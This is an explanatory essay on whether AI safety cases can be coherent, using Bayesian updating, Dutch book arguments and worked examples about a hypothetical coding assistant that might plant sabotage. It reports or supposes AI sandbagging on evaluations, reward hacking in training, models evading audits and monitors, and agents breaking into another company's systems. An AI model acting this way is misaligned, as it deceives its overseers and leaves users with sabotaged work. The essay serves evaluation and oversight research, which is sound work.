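# Can an AI safety case be coherent if every evaluation result raises confidence?

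## What is a safety case, and what does it mean for an evaluation to raise confidence?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The system's developer usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to release a product. A reviewer inside or outside the organisation then examines it, and it goes to the people who decide. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a safety case from a test report or a checklist of good practice because it has to argue for an outcome, namely that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, and because the reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

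Safety cases come from heavy industry. The British nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Safety assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally meant following rules about product design. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave developers little reason to assess the safety of a whole system. Safety cases spread as the alternative, later reaching defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think well of them.

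AI developers became interested in safety cases around 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research agenda that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. Safety cases appeal partly because there is no settled rulebook for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), and they let a developer choose methods that suit a particular system if it can defend the choice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* followed in September 2026, two months after the company's own AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, and it treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing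 frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had already introduced.

A safety case needs an argument because testing alone would take too long to show that serious harms are sufficiently rare. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that if a system has run for some number of hours without failure, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for the same number again without failure is only about 50%. Establishing a failure rate of one in a billion hours by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Aviation authorities still certify aircraft because they know a good deal besides the test record, and the argument is how they bring in that other knowledge.

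### The parts of a safety case

The rest of this section uses a hypothetical example in which a software company wants its engineers to use an AI coding assistant but worries that the assistant might secretly plant flaws in the code it writes. The company's top-level claim, which the whole safety case exists to support, is that "over six months of use by our engineers, the assistant poses no unacceptable risk of harm from sabotaged code." This claim covers only that period and those users, so the company would need a new case if it later opened the assistant to the public.

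Nobody can check that claim directly, so the company breaks it into subclaims:

- The assistant attempts sabotage in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks.
- Human reviewers catch nearly all the attempts that do occur.

An argument step connects these subclaims to the claim above them. The step usually needs a further premise, called a side-claim, which is easy to leave unstated. Here the side-claim is that reviewers see all the code the assistant writes. If they don't, the top-level claim could be false even if both subclaims are true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in a hypothetical case about cyberattacks. Three subclaims about monitoring, revising the safety case and shutting the system down are meant to establish that a developer can take its AI offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. They do so only if staff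 carry out the three activities one after another with no delay in between, which a reviewer might well doubt.

The evidence is at the bottom of the structure. The company's evidence for the first subclaim is a test of 200 staged coding tasks, each with an opportunity and some incentive to plant a flaw. Its evidence for the second is a trial in which staff hid flaws in ordinary code and counted how many the reviewers found.

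A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or a step in the argument. Barrett and colleagues classify defeaters by which of these they target. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence against the claim, such as an engineer finding a planted flaw in a live project. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, as when the company learns that its scoring program overlooks a class of flaws. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For example, if the assistant recognised the 200 tasks as a test, its clean record may be accurate but provide little evidence about its conduct in ordinary work.

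### What an evaluation delivers

An evaluation is a planned test of an AI model, such as the 200 staged tasks, whose possible results can be listed in advance. Other evaluations put harmful requests to a model and count refusals, or have people try to break its safeguards (red-teaming). Each produces a record of behaviour under particular conditions, often reduced to one figure. For example, Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that misaligned outcomes on an internal OpenAI benchmark of computer use fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Drawing a conclusion from that benchmark about millions of people using Astra requires a further argument step, which may be weak. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a complaint of this sort that Anthropic made in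 November 2026: refusal rates on single prompts may not show how a model behaves once a conversation develops.

Before it runs the test, the company should list the possible results so that exactly one of them will occur. For the coding assistant, the list could be "no sabotage found", "sabotage found" and "no result reported". The last entry is needed because companies sometimes abandon tests or don't share the reports. Without it, the probabilities on the list would not cover everything that might happen.

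Writing the list early also makes it much harder for a company to explain away a bad result. Suppose the test turns up three planted flaws. If the company hadn't defined "sabotage found" beforehand, it could decide afterwards that these were ordinary programming errors, or that the real purpose of the test was to try out the scoring program. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar recommendation. It reviews Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The paper recommends that a safety case of this kind state what observed behaviour would make it invalid, because several of the abilities whose absence keeps the model safe also make a product more useful, so the developer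 is working to add them.

### How a result changes a probability

Let C be the subclaim that the assistant attempts sabotage in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. Before the test, the company gives C a probability of 0.80, called the *prior* probability. The probability that C is false is therefore 0.20, so the odds on C are 0.80 / 0.20, or 4 to 1.

A *conditional* probability is the probability that one thing is true if another is. The company thinks that if C is true, the test will find no sabotage with probability 0.90. If C is false, a clean result is still possible (200 tasks may not be enough, or the flaws may be well hidden), and the company gives it a probability of 0.30. The probability that C is true and the test comes out clean is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. The overall probability of a clean result is 0.72 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.78.

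After a clean result, the company needs the *posterior* probability, which is the probability of C given that result. This is the share of clean outcomes in which C is true, or 0.72 / 0.78 ≈ 0.92.

Bayes' rule does the same job, and in its odds form it is quicker:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how probable the result is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. For the clean result, that is 0.90 / 0.30 = 3. Multiplying the starting odds of 4 to 1 by 3 gives odds of 12 to 1, which is a probability of 12/13, again about 0.92. The table shows this calculation for every result on the list, using made-up numbers.

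| Result | Probability if C is true | Probability if C is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage found | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.92 |
| Sabotage found | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1/12 | 0.25 |
| No result reported | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1/2 | 0.67 |

A result raises confidence in a claim when its likelihood ratio is above 1 and lowers it when the ratio is below 1. If a test is so easy that a dangerous assistant would pass it as often as a harmless one, the ratio is 1 and passing it leaves confidence unchanged. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues ask whether the evidence for Gemini would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false.

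A posterior can be high because the prior was high, even if the evidence is weak, so Barrett and colleagues look at the change from prior to posterior. One measure they discuss is subtraction, which gives 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12 for the clean result.

In practice, people make these numbers up, which is an obvious objection to using them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues left point estimates out of their main text because the likelihoods were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. By their count, only one of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) thought well of numerical methods. The subjectivity of the numbers matters a great deal for deciding whether confidence should be 0.92 or 0.85, but less for coherence, which depends on whether each result raises or lowers the probability.

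### The puzzle

Suppose the company runs its test, finds nothing, and announces, "No misbehaviour was found, so the model is safe." Now suppose instead that the test uncovers several planted flaws, and the company announces, "Misbehaviour was found, so our tests work and the model is safe."

Neither announcement is absurd on its own. The table supports the first as a reason for more confidence, though not as enough to call the system "safe". Feakins and colleagues object when developers call a system safe because they could not find anything wrong with it. They do not deny that a clean test is worth something, but they consider it too little, because engineers should be able to point to careful decisions throughout development.

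The second announcement answers a real doubt, which is that a test that has never caught anything may be unable to. One objection Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues raise against the Gemini case is that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. A company whose test has exposed sabotage can show that the test detects at least some of it, and can then fix what it found. Safety engineers disagree about how much confidence this should add. Diemert and colleagues describe one school that thinks resolving a defeater, or a reason to doubt the argument, only restores the confidence people had before the doubt was raised. A rival school thinks that finding and resolving the defeater should leave confidence higher than before.

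A company has a problem if it is prepared to make both announcements, even though the reasoning behind each seemed plausible. The day before the test, it already knows that tomorrow it will be more confident that the model is safe, whatever the result. If either result would justify more confidence, the company could apparently be more confident today and skip the 200 tasks, so it is hard to see what the test is for.

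### Three meanings of "confidence"

Some of the puzzle's grip comes from the word "confidence", which people in this field use for at least three things.

So far, "confidence" has meant the probability of the claim, but it can also mean the amount of evidence behind that probability. One engineer may give C a probability of 0.80 on a hunch, and another may give it 0.80 after a year of testing. The second engineer has far more evidence, so a single new result should probably change her estimate less. Several of the numerical methods that Diemert and colleagues survey record this separately, with one quantity for belief and another for uncertainty.

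Confidence can also mean the precision of an estimate. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish claims that contain a numerical estimate, such as a failure rate, from absolute claims, such as "the system has no faults". Confidence in a numerical estimate reflects uncertainty about the quantity, while confidence in an absolute claim is the subjective probability that the claim is true.

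Confidence in one of these senses can fall while confidence in the others rises. In another constructed case, the assistant sabotages 2 tasks out of 200. The estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 3.6%. The company extends the test to 2,000 tasks and finds 20 cases of sabotage. The estimate is still 1%, but the interval has shrunk to roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. Claim C, that the rate is below 0.1%, was doubtful after the first 200 tasks and is now almost certainly false. A spokesman who said that the longer test had "increased our confidence" would be right in that there is ten times as much evidence and the estimate is much more precise, but he would mislead anyone who took him to mean that claim C was now more likely to be true.

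A claim may itself contain a probability, which can be confused with the probability that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and adds that such forecasts come true 95% of the time. The 95% measures how much trust the forecast deserves. Similarly, "fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks" is part of C, while 0.80 is the probability the company assigns to C being true. From here on, "confidence" means the probability that a stated safety claim is true, unless stated otherwise.

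## Why can every possible result not raise a single probability?

The company in the last section expected the test to raise its confidence in its coding assistant, whether or not the test uncovered sabotage. If its confidence is a single probability and it updates by Bayes' rule, the two results can't both raise that probability. The probability before the test equals the average of the possible probabilities after it, weighted by how likely each result is, and an average can't be lower than every number that goes into it. This equality is often called conservation of expected evidence, and it follows from the definition of conditional probability.

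### The proof

Let S be a safety claim, and let R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ be the possible results of an evaluation, listed so that exactly one of them will occur. If S is true, it is true together with exactly one of those results. The probability of S is therefore the sum of the probabilities of these combinations:

P(S) = P(S and R₁) + P(S and R₂) + … + P(S and Rₙ)

The probability of S and R₁ together is the probability of R₁ times the probability of S given R₁. Rewriting every term this way gives the law of total probability:

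**P(S) = P(R₁) × P(S given R₁) + … + P(Rₙ) × P(S given Rₙ)**

The probabilities of the results add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the later probabilities. If all of them were above P(S), their average would be too, which is impossible because the average equals P(S). So if one result that might occur would raise the probability of S, another must lower it. For the coding assistant's three results in the last section's table, the average is 0.78 × 0.92 + 0.16 × 0.25 + 0.06 × 0.67, or about 0.80, which was the company's initial probability.

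When there are only two results, a pass supports S if and only if a fail counts against it. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, state this for any event and its opposite, provided the probabilities are precise. Ranges of probabilities can behave differently, as a later section explains. The rule doesn't determine which result supports S. The company could hold that finding sabotage supports S if it can explain why a safe assistant would be more likely than an unsafe one to produce that result, but it would then have to treat a clean test as evidence against S.

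The name "conservation of expected evidence" spread through a 2007 essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, but the mathematics is much older. A reference entry with the same title on the forum LessWrong gives "the law of total expectation" and "the law of iterated expectations" as alternative names. Yudkowsky takes his main example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. The court took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and it took a good life as proof too, because witches try to appear virtuous. Anyone who followed a single trial would have heard only one of these arguments, and it might have sounded reasonable, but Spee saw enough trials to hear both. The reader of a safety case is usually in the same position as someone who followed a single trial, since the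 developer writes up only the result it got.

### A test the company expects to pass

The rule also limits how far each result can move confidence. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the company gives S a probability of 0.90 before a pass/fail test. It thinks a safe assistant would pass with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.40. The overall probability of a pass is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895, which leaves 0.105 for a fail. Then:

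- P(S given pass) = 0.855 / 0.895 ≈ 0.955
- P(S given fail) = 0.045 / 0.105 ≈ 0.429

A pass raises confidence by about 0.055 and a fail lowers it by about 0.471. The fall is roughly 8.5 times the rise, and a pass is roughly 8.5 times as likely as a fail. These ratios have to match, because the possible rise and the possible fall must cancel out on average:

**fall = rise × P(pass) / P(fail)**

A test that the company expects to pass can therefore add little confidence, and if a pass adds any, a fail must lower confidence by much more. If the company were 99% sure of a pass, a fail would have to lower confidence 99 times as much as a pass raised it. Confidence can't drop by more than the 0.90 it started with, so a pass could add at most 0.90 / 99, or about 0.009.

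The company also can't play down a fail without weakening the support it would get from a pass. Suppose it decides that a fail would lower confidence only to 0.85. If the chance of a fail is still 0.105, a pass could then raise confidence only to about 0.906. Yudkowsky likewise argues that when people prepare excuses for unwelcome evidence, they weaken the welcome evidence to a matching degree.

A test can be worth running even though the company can't expect it to raise its confidence. The standard explanation comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that someone who chooses by expected payoff, and who can look at evidence for free before choosing, never expects to do worse by looking. She expects to do better if some result would change her choice. Suppose that releasing a safe assistant is worth 1 to the company, releasing an unsafe one is worth −5, and withholding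 the assistant is worth 0. Releasing it untested has an expected value of 0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 5 = 0.40. If the company tests first and releases only after a pass, the expected value is 0.855 × 1 − 0.04 × 5 = 0.655, since there is only a 0.04 chance that the assistant is unsafe and passes anyway. The company's average confidence is still 0.90, but it avoids most of the bad releases. If it would release the assistant after either result, the test adds no value to this decision.

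### The betting argument

The proof is about the probabilities the company assigns today, including P(S given fail). It doesn't show that the company must adopt P(S given fail) as its new probability of S after a fail. Philosophers have used bets to argue that the company should.

Imagine a ticket that pays 1 dollar if S is true and nothing otherwise. The company's safety manager gives S a probability of 0.90, so she is willing to buy or sell the ticket for 90 cents. She also knows that her probability will be at least 0.95 after the test, whatever the result. A bookmaker buys a ticket from her today for 90 cents. After the test, he offers to sell it back for 95 cents, and she accepts because she now thinks it is worth at least that much. She has then lost 5 cents, whether or not S is true.

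Philosophers call a set of bets like this a *Dutch book*. The person accepts each bet as fair, but together they guarantee her a loss. Bas van Fraassen (1995) explains the idea with a simpler trade in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*. A boy sells three marbles for one block, knowing that in a year he will happily pay nine blocks to get them back.

The ticket trade works only against someone whose price goes up after every result. David Lewis devised a more general strategy, which Paul Teller published in 1973 and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out as a series of four bets. It also catches a manager who responds correctly to a pass but plans to move to 0.95 after a fail, when her own numbers imply 0.429. With the figures above, it works like this:

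1. Before the test, she sells the bookmaker a ticket on S for 43 cents, on the understanding that a pass cancels the sale. This is a fair price by her lights, because the sale stands only if the assistant fails.
2. She also pays him 5.5 cents for an insurance policy that pays out 52 cents after a fail. This is fair too, since she gives a fail a probability of 0.105.
3. If the assistant passes, the ticket sale is off and she has lost the 5.5 cents.
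4. If the assistant fails, she buys the ticket back for 95 cents, which is 52 cents more than she received. The insurance covers the 52 cents, and she has again lost the 5.5 cents.

### How far the betting argument carries

The manager could refuse to bet. She might even make a certain profit, if a bookmaker sold her the first ticket at 90 cents and bought it back at 95. For this reason, many defenders of Dutch book arguments treat the loss as a symptom of the problem they object to, which is that she values the same ticket in two incompatible ways.

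This is less clearly a fault when the two valuations are made at different times. If one engineer sells the ticket at 90 cents and a colleague buys it at 95, the bookmaker makes 5 cents, but the engineers may simply disagree. David Christensen argued that bets made over time do not reveal the kind of inconsistency that bets made at a single time do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this argument would also excuse someone who openly plans to violate Bayes' rule.

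Lewis's strategy also depends on the manager having a plan, because the bookmaker can't set the prices unless he knows before the test how she will respond to a fail. If she has no plan and jumps to 0.95 on the day, he can't guarantee a profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore concludes that the argument shows at most that people shouldn't commit themselves in advance to a rule other than Bayes'. This is a serious limitation if the aim is to govern all changes of mind, but it matters less for a safety case, where a developer ought to say beforehand what each result would mean so that reviewers have something to check.

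The most discussed objection is that the argument also seems to support an implausible principle. In 1984 van Fraassen used similar bets to defend Reflection, the principle that, on the supposition that your probability for a claim will be some number tomorrow, your probability today should be the same number. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, reports that most philosophers find this implausible. In a counterexample by William Talbott, a woman is almost certain that she ate spaghetti last night. She eats it about one night in ten, so in a year, when she has forgotten the dinner, her probability that she ate spaghetti that night will be about 0.1. Reflection would require her to lower her probability now, which she obviously shouldn't do. In another counterexample, from Christensen, a man has taken a drug that will make him believe, an hour from now, that he can fly.

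If the betting argument supports a false principle, perhaps it shouldn't persuade anyone about Bayes' rule either. Rescorla thinks the two cases differ. Van Fraassen's bookmaker exploits someone who violates Reflection by offering the last bet only if her later probability has a particular value, so he has to know that probability. If he misjudges it, she may make money. In the argument for Bayes' rule, the bookmaker doesn't need to know her later probability, though Rescorla leaves open whether that argument succeeds. He doesn't need to know it in the ticket trade either, because he makes the same offer after every result.

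Rachael Briggs holds that people who violate Reflection may only be doubting their future selves, whereas those who violate Bayes' rule are incoherent. Anna Mahtani replies in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* that Briggs's test for coherence is too strict, because it counts some cases of mere self-doubt as incoherent. Maher holds in *Diachronic Rationality* that rationality does not require Reflection and that the betting argument for it is fallacious, but that under suitable conditions it is still irrational to change one's probabilities in a way that violates it.

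This dispute is unresolved, but it does little to help a company that plans to be more confident after every result. In the counterexamples, people expect their later opinion to be worse than their present one because they will have forgotten something or taken a drug. The company could likewise say that it will be 95% confident if the assistant fails, although it thinks today that a fail would justify only 43%. These beliefs are consistent, but they give a reviewer good reason to ignore the 95%, so the company can hardly use that figure to support its safety case.

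By 1995 van Fraassen had stopped relying on bets, since he thought they might rest on too simple a model of how people decide. He instead imagines a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news, even though his own manual implies that he will put the chance below 20% by morning, whatever data arrive overnight. The forecast is flawed even if no one bets against him, because listeners want the best available estimate and his own procedures show that 50% is too high. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they think they may later hold. He points out that anyone who updates by Bayes' rule on a complete list of mutually exclusive results satisfies this requirement automatically. The requirement is weaker than conservation of expected evidence, which fixes the average as well as the range, but it still rules out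 a rise after every result.

### When the rule applies

If a developer's confidence is a single probability and every result would raise it, the developer must have broken at least one of these conditions:

- **The claim stays fixed.** The probabilities before and after the test must be about the same claim. If the company finds sabotage, retrains the assistant and then reports its confidence in the new version, it has changed the claim, and the average needn't hold.
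- **The list of results is complete, and exactly one will occur.** A list without "no result reported" is incomplete. Overlapping results cause trouble too, as Dmitri Gallow has shown. Suppose the company will hear either "it passed the coding half" or "it passed the browsing half", and both may be true. If it updates only on the statement it hears, either one can raise its probability that the assistant passed both halves.
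- **The company knows the reporting rule.** It has to use the probability of receiving a report of a pass, which may differ from the probability of a pass if someone chooses which results to send on.
- **The company updates by Bayes' rule.** Its confidence after a fail must be the probability it gave S on the supposition of a fail before the test. Otherwise the earlier numbers may average out perfectly while the confidence it later reports does not.

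## When can good and bad results both be good news?

A company can meet all of these conditions and still be glad it ran a test, whatever the result. When it says it is "more confident", it may mean that it is in a better position than it would have been without the test. It may also be talking about a different claim than before, or using "confidence" to mean something other than a probability. All of these uses can be coherent, but none of them makes a failing result evidence that the tested model is safe.

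### Better than not testing

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the company gives its coding assistant a 0.80 probability of being safe and could release it untested. A safe assistant would pass the test with probability 0.85 and an unsafe one with probability 0.20. If the assistant fails, the company will repair it and expects the repaired version to be safe with probability 0.85.

The chance of a pass is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.72, and a pass raises the probability of safety to 0.68 / 0.72 ≈ 0.944. After a fail and a repair, the probability is 0.85. Both figures are above the 0.80 for an untested product, so the company can truthfully say that either result leaves it with a product that is more likely to be safe.

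However, once the company commits to this plan, its confidence in what it will release rises from 0.80 to 0.72 × 0.944 + 0.28 × 0.85 = 0.918, and a fail then lowers it to 0.85.

| Claim | Before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original assistant is safe | 0.80 | 0.944 | 0.429 |
| The assistant we release is safe | 0.918 | 0.944 | 0.85 |

Each row obeys the averaging rule. Both results raise confidence only if the company compares the 0.80 in the first row with the confidence after each result in the second. The improvement from 0.80 to 0.918 is real, but it comes from the decision to test and repair, so the company can claim it before any result arrives.

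### What supports the figure for the repaired model?

The 0.85 probability of safety after repair needs separate evidence, because an assistant that has just failed has only a 0.43 probability of being safe. If repairs never damage a safe assistant, they must fix about 74% of the unsafe assistants that fail to raise the probability to 0.85. If they fix only 40%, the probability is 0.66, and a fail is bad news even compared with not testing. The plan would still be worth following, since it would give a safe release with probability 0.86.

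Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposed a plan of this kind in 2025, though its author writes in a personal capacity. The title refers to the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. Under the plan, a developer audits a model several times during training, using many methods in parallel. If an audit finds signs of misalignment (roughly, that the model is pursuing aims its developers did not intend), the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary and tries again. The developer releases the model once the audits find no such signs, and looks for causes again if later monitoring finds a serious warning sign.

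The plan depends on two hypotheses: that this loop will probably produce a model with no warning signs after a fairly small number of rounds, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. The second would have to support a figure like 0.85. The essay offers a limited example from Anthropic's work. Tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found reward hacking on coding tasks, where a model exploits the scoring instead of doing the task properly. Changes to the training reduced the problem but didn't remove it, and Anthropic released the model because it judged the release worthwhile on balance.

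Under the proposal, only some failures count as progress. If attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer is supposed to change plans and explain why alignment looks intractable. Some warning signs, such as evidence that the model is reasoning about how to evade several audits, also count against the audits. In that case the developer shouldn't simply retrain the model and rely on the same audits again.

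A retest helps only if the repair hasn't spoiled the test. In the constructed example, if the test works as well on the repaired assistant as it did on the original, a second pass raises the probability of safety from 0.85 to about 0.96. If the repair only taught the assistant to pass the test, that probability is still about 0.43, and the second pass doesn't change it.

The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a numerical example of the difference between using a test to discard models and training models to pass it. A developer has a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce misaligned models. Its test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea, Bayes' rule gives a 50% probability that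 the first model to pass is aligned. If the developer instead penalises failing the test during training, the post estimates the probability at about 10%, based on a judgment that training would make detectably misaligned models undetectably misaligned.

The 50% also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently, and a commenter objects that they are probably correlated. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. One fail followed by one pass then leaves the probability of alignment at 10%, because the two results cancel out. After two fails and a pass, it is about 1%. The discarded models are still evidence about the next one, so a developer has to account for them when it reports the pass.

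The bumpers loop falls between throwing models away and training against the test, since developers use what they learned from one failure in the next attempt. Anthropic accepts that each round puts some selection pressure on the audits. It considers it plausible that a developer with a large and varied set of excellent audits could go through thousands of rounds without much harm, but with only two or three audits, a handful of rounds could produce a model that evades them. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* raises a similar objection to training on human ratings, which selects for problems people systematically overlook, and extends it to organisations that iterate until they see no problems.

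One response is to keep some tests out of the repair process. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about misalignment detectors, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals that correlate with alignment. Developers therefore have to choose which to train on and which to hold back, and the signals they hold back determine how well they can measure alignment afterwards.

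*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence that repairing a model can improve its results on tests that weren't used in the repair. The researchers had AI agents develop training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and reward hacking, in small open models. The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure, and the researchers hid a further benchmark from them. For all ten failures, models trained with the leading method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. Nearly all the comparisons in a separate conversational audit also showed improvement. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise, so if a company repairs a model against one test, a pass on that same test may not show that the repair works more broadly.

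These results still don't supply a number like 0.85. A model can improve on its predecessor and remain unsafe. The best method for reducing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) closed only 26% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmarks it targeted. Chen and colleagues also warn that fixing one failure can worsen another, and they did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training. *V and V takes on pacing the frontier*, a forum post on verification and validation, recommends turning each discovered failure into new tests and recording what nobody has checked. A company that did this would have a better basis for its figure than one that only patched the failure it saw.

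The audits must also be able to find the problem. *AuditBench* (2026) describes earlier exercises in which human teams searched for behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In one exercise, three of four teams found a hidden reward-hacking objective, but in another, teams that could see only a model's inputs and outputs could not reliably identify which models were sandbagging. Anthropic proposes a harder check, in which researchers who know all the audits try to build a misaligned model that gets past them. If they succeed, the audits look inadequate. If they fail, Anthropic counts this as only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

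### Changing the claim

In the original puzzle, the company responded to planted flaws by announcing that its tests worked and the model was safe. "Our test can detect sabotage" and "the assistant is safe" are different claims, and the same result can raise confidence in one while lowering confidence in the other. If finding sabotage makes the company more confident in its test, finding none must make it slightly less confident.

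The switch is harder to notice when both claims are reasons for allowing a release. Suppose the company tests whether its assistant could carry out a serious cyberattack. If the score is low, the company argues in its safety case that the assistant can't carry out such an attack, but if the score is high, it argues that the safeguards would stop one.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the company starts with a probability of 0.70 that the assistant lacks the ability. A low score has a probability of 0.95 if the assistant lacks the ability and 0.20 if it has it. The company also gives a probability of 0.90 to the claim that its safeguards would stop an attack by an assistant able to attempt one, and it treats this claim as independent of both ability and score. The release is acceptable if the assistant lacks the ability, the safeguards would stop such an attack, or both.

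| Claim | Before the test | After a low score | After a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant lacks the ability | 0.70 | 0.917 | 0.127 |
| The safeguards would hold | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| At least one of these is true | 0.970 | 0.992 | 0.913 |

A high score leaves confidence in the safeguards at 0.90 but raises the chance that neither claim is true from 3% to 8.7%. The actual chance may be higher, since an assistant that is better at cyberattacks may also be better at getting round safeguards. A company that reports only the claim it is currently relying on will not show this increase. It will report 0.917 after a low score and 0.90 after a high one, and both look like improvements on 0.70.

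It is fine to rely on safeguards when a model turns out to be capable, and the bumpers proposal lets developers build them selectively as evidence comes in. If a high score leads the company to strengthen its safeguards until they would hold with probability 0.97, the combined figure becomes 0.974, slightly better than the 0.970 it had without a test. But if the company had planned to do this all along, the combined figure before the test was 0.987, so the high score lowers it and is still bad news. The company also has to support the 0.97 with tests of the safeguards, because the capability score is not evidence for it.

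### More evidence

Any informative result, good or bad, adds to the company's evidence. In *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, the economist calls the amount of relevant evidence the *weight* of an argument. He argues that new relevant evidence may raise or lower a probability but always increases the weight, because it gives the conclusion a more substantial basis. Weight is something like the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, while probability reflects the difference between them. A company can therefore expect every such result to add weight without violating any rule of probability.

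This is much less reassuring than it sounds. Weight measures only how much evidence there is, so it is the same for "the assistant is safe" and "the assistant is unsafe". A company that became "more confident" in this sense after finding 20 planted flaws would also be more confident that the assistant was unsafe.

Even the claim that weight always increases is open to dispute. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, gives the example of an urn with 90 red lottery tickets and 10 blue ones. If every ticket is equally likely to be drawn, the probability of blue is 0.1. You then learn that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where the proportion of blue tickets is anywhere from 0.2 to 1. This information is relevant, but it makes your evidence about the draw vaguer. Jochen Runde makes the related point that new evidence can reveal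 that the existing evidence was more limited than people thought. This could easily happen with an evaluation, for instance if the company discovered that its assistant had recognised all 200 staged tasks as a test.

The philosopher James Joyce separates three properties of evidence. *Balance* is how strongly the evidence favours one side, *weight* is how much relevant evidence there is, and *specificity* is how sharply it distinguishes the truth of the claim from the alternatives. In these terms, there is more information about the draw in the urn example, but it is less specific. Peden instead says that the weight itself has fallen. He defends Henry Kyburg's measure, in which weight falls as the range of probabilities widens. The disagreement is partly about words, but it means that "we have more evidence" needs explaining before a reviewer can rely on it.

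### A more precise estimate

Keynes points out that more evidence can make an estimate less precise, for example by ruling out the middle values and leaving only the extremes. In some cases, though, every possible result makes an estimate more precise.

Suppose the company estimates that its safeguards would hold up against expert attackers for 40 hours, with a standard deviation of 10 hours. (The standard deviation measures how widely the plausible values spread around the estimate.) It runs a trial whose measurement error also has a standard deviation of 10 hours, and it models both uncertainties with the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and after the trial it is:

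**new variance = 1 / (1 / old variance + 1 / noise variance)**

This formula doesn't include the measured value, so the new standard deviation is about 7.1 hours whatever the result. The company therefore knows before the trial that its estimate will become more precise.

The company's confidence that its safeguards are good enough can still fall sharply. Suppose they need to last at least 30 hours, and before the trial the probability that they will is 0.84. If the attackers take 60 hours, the estimate rises to 50 hours and the probability to above 0.99. If the attackers take 10 hours, the estimate falls to 25 hours and the probability to 0.24. The two estimates are equally and fairly precise, but in the second case the safeguards are probably inadequate.

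This guarantee depends on the company knowing how noisy the trial is. If it doesn't know, a surprising measurement may make it suspect more noise than it had assumed, and its estimate may become less precise.

The same guarantee doesn't hold for pass rates, even in a very simple model. Suppose the company describes its uncertainty about an assistant's pass rate with a Beta distribution, a standard way of spreading probability over rates between 0 and 1. Beta(a, b) has an average of a / (a + b) and a variance of ab / [(a + b)² × (a + b + 1)]. Each pass adds 1 to a, and each fail adds 1 to b.

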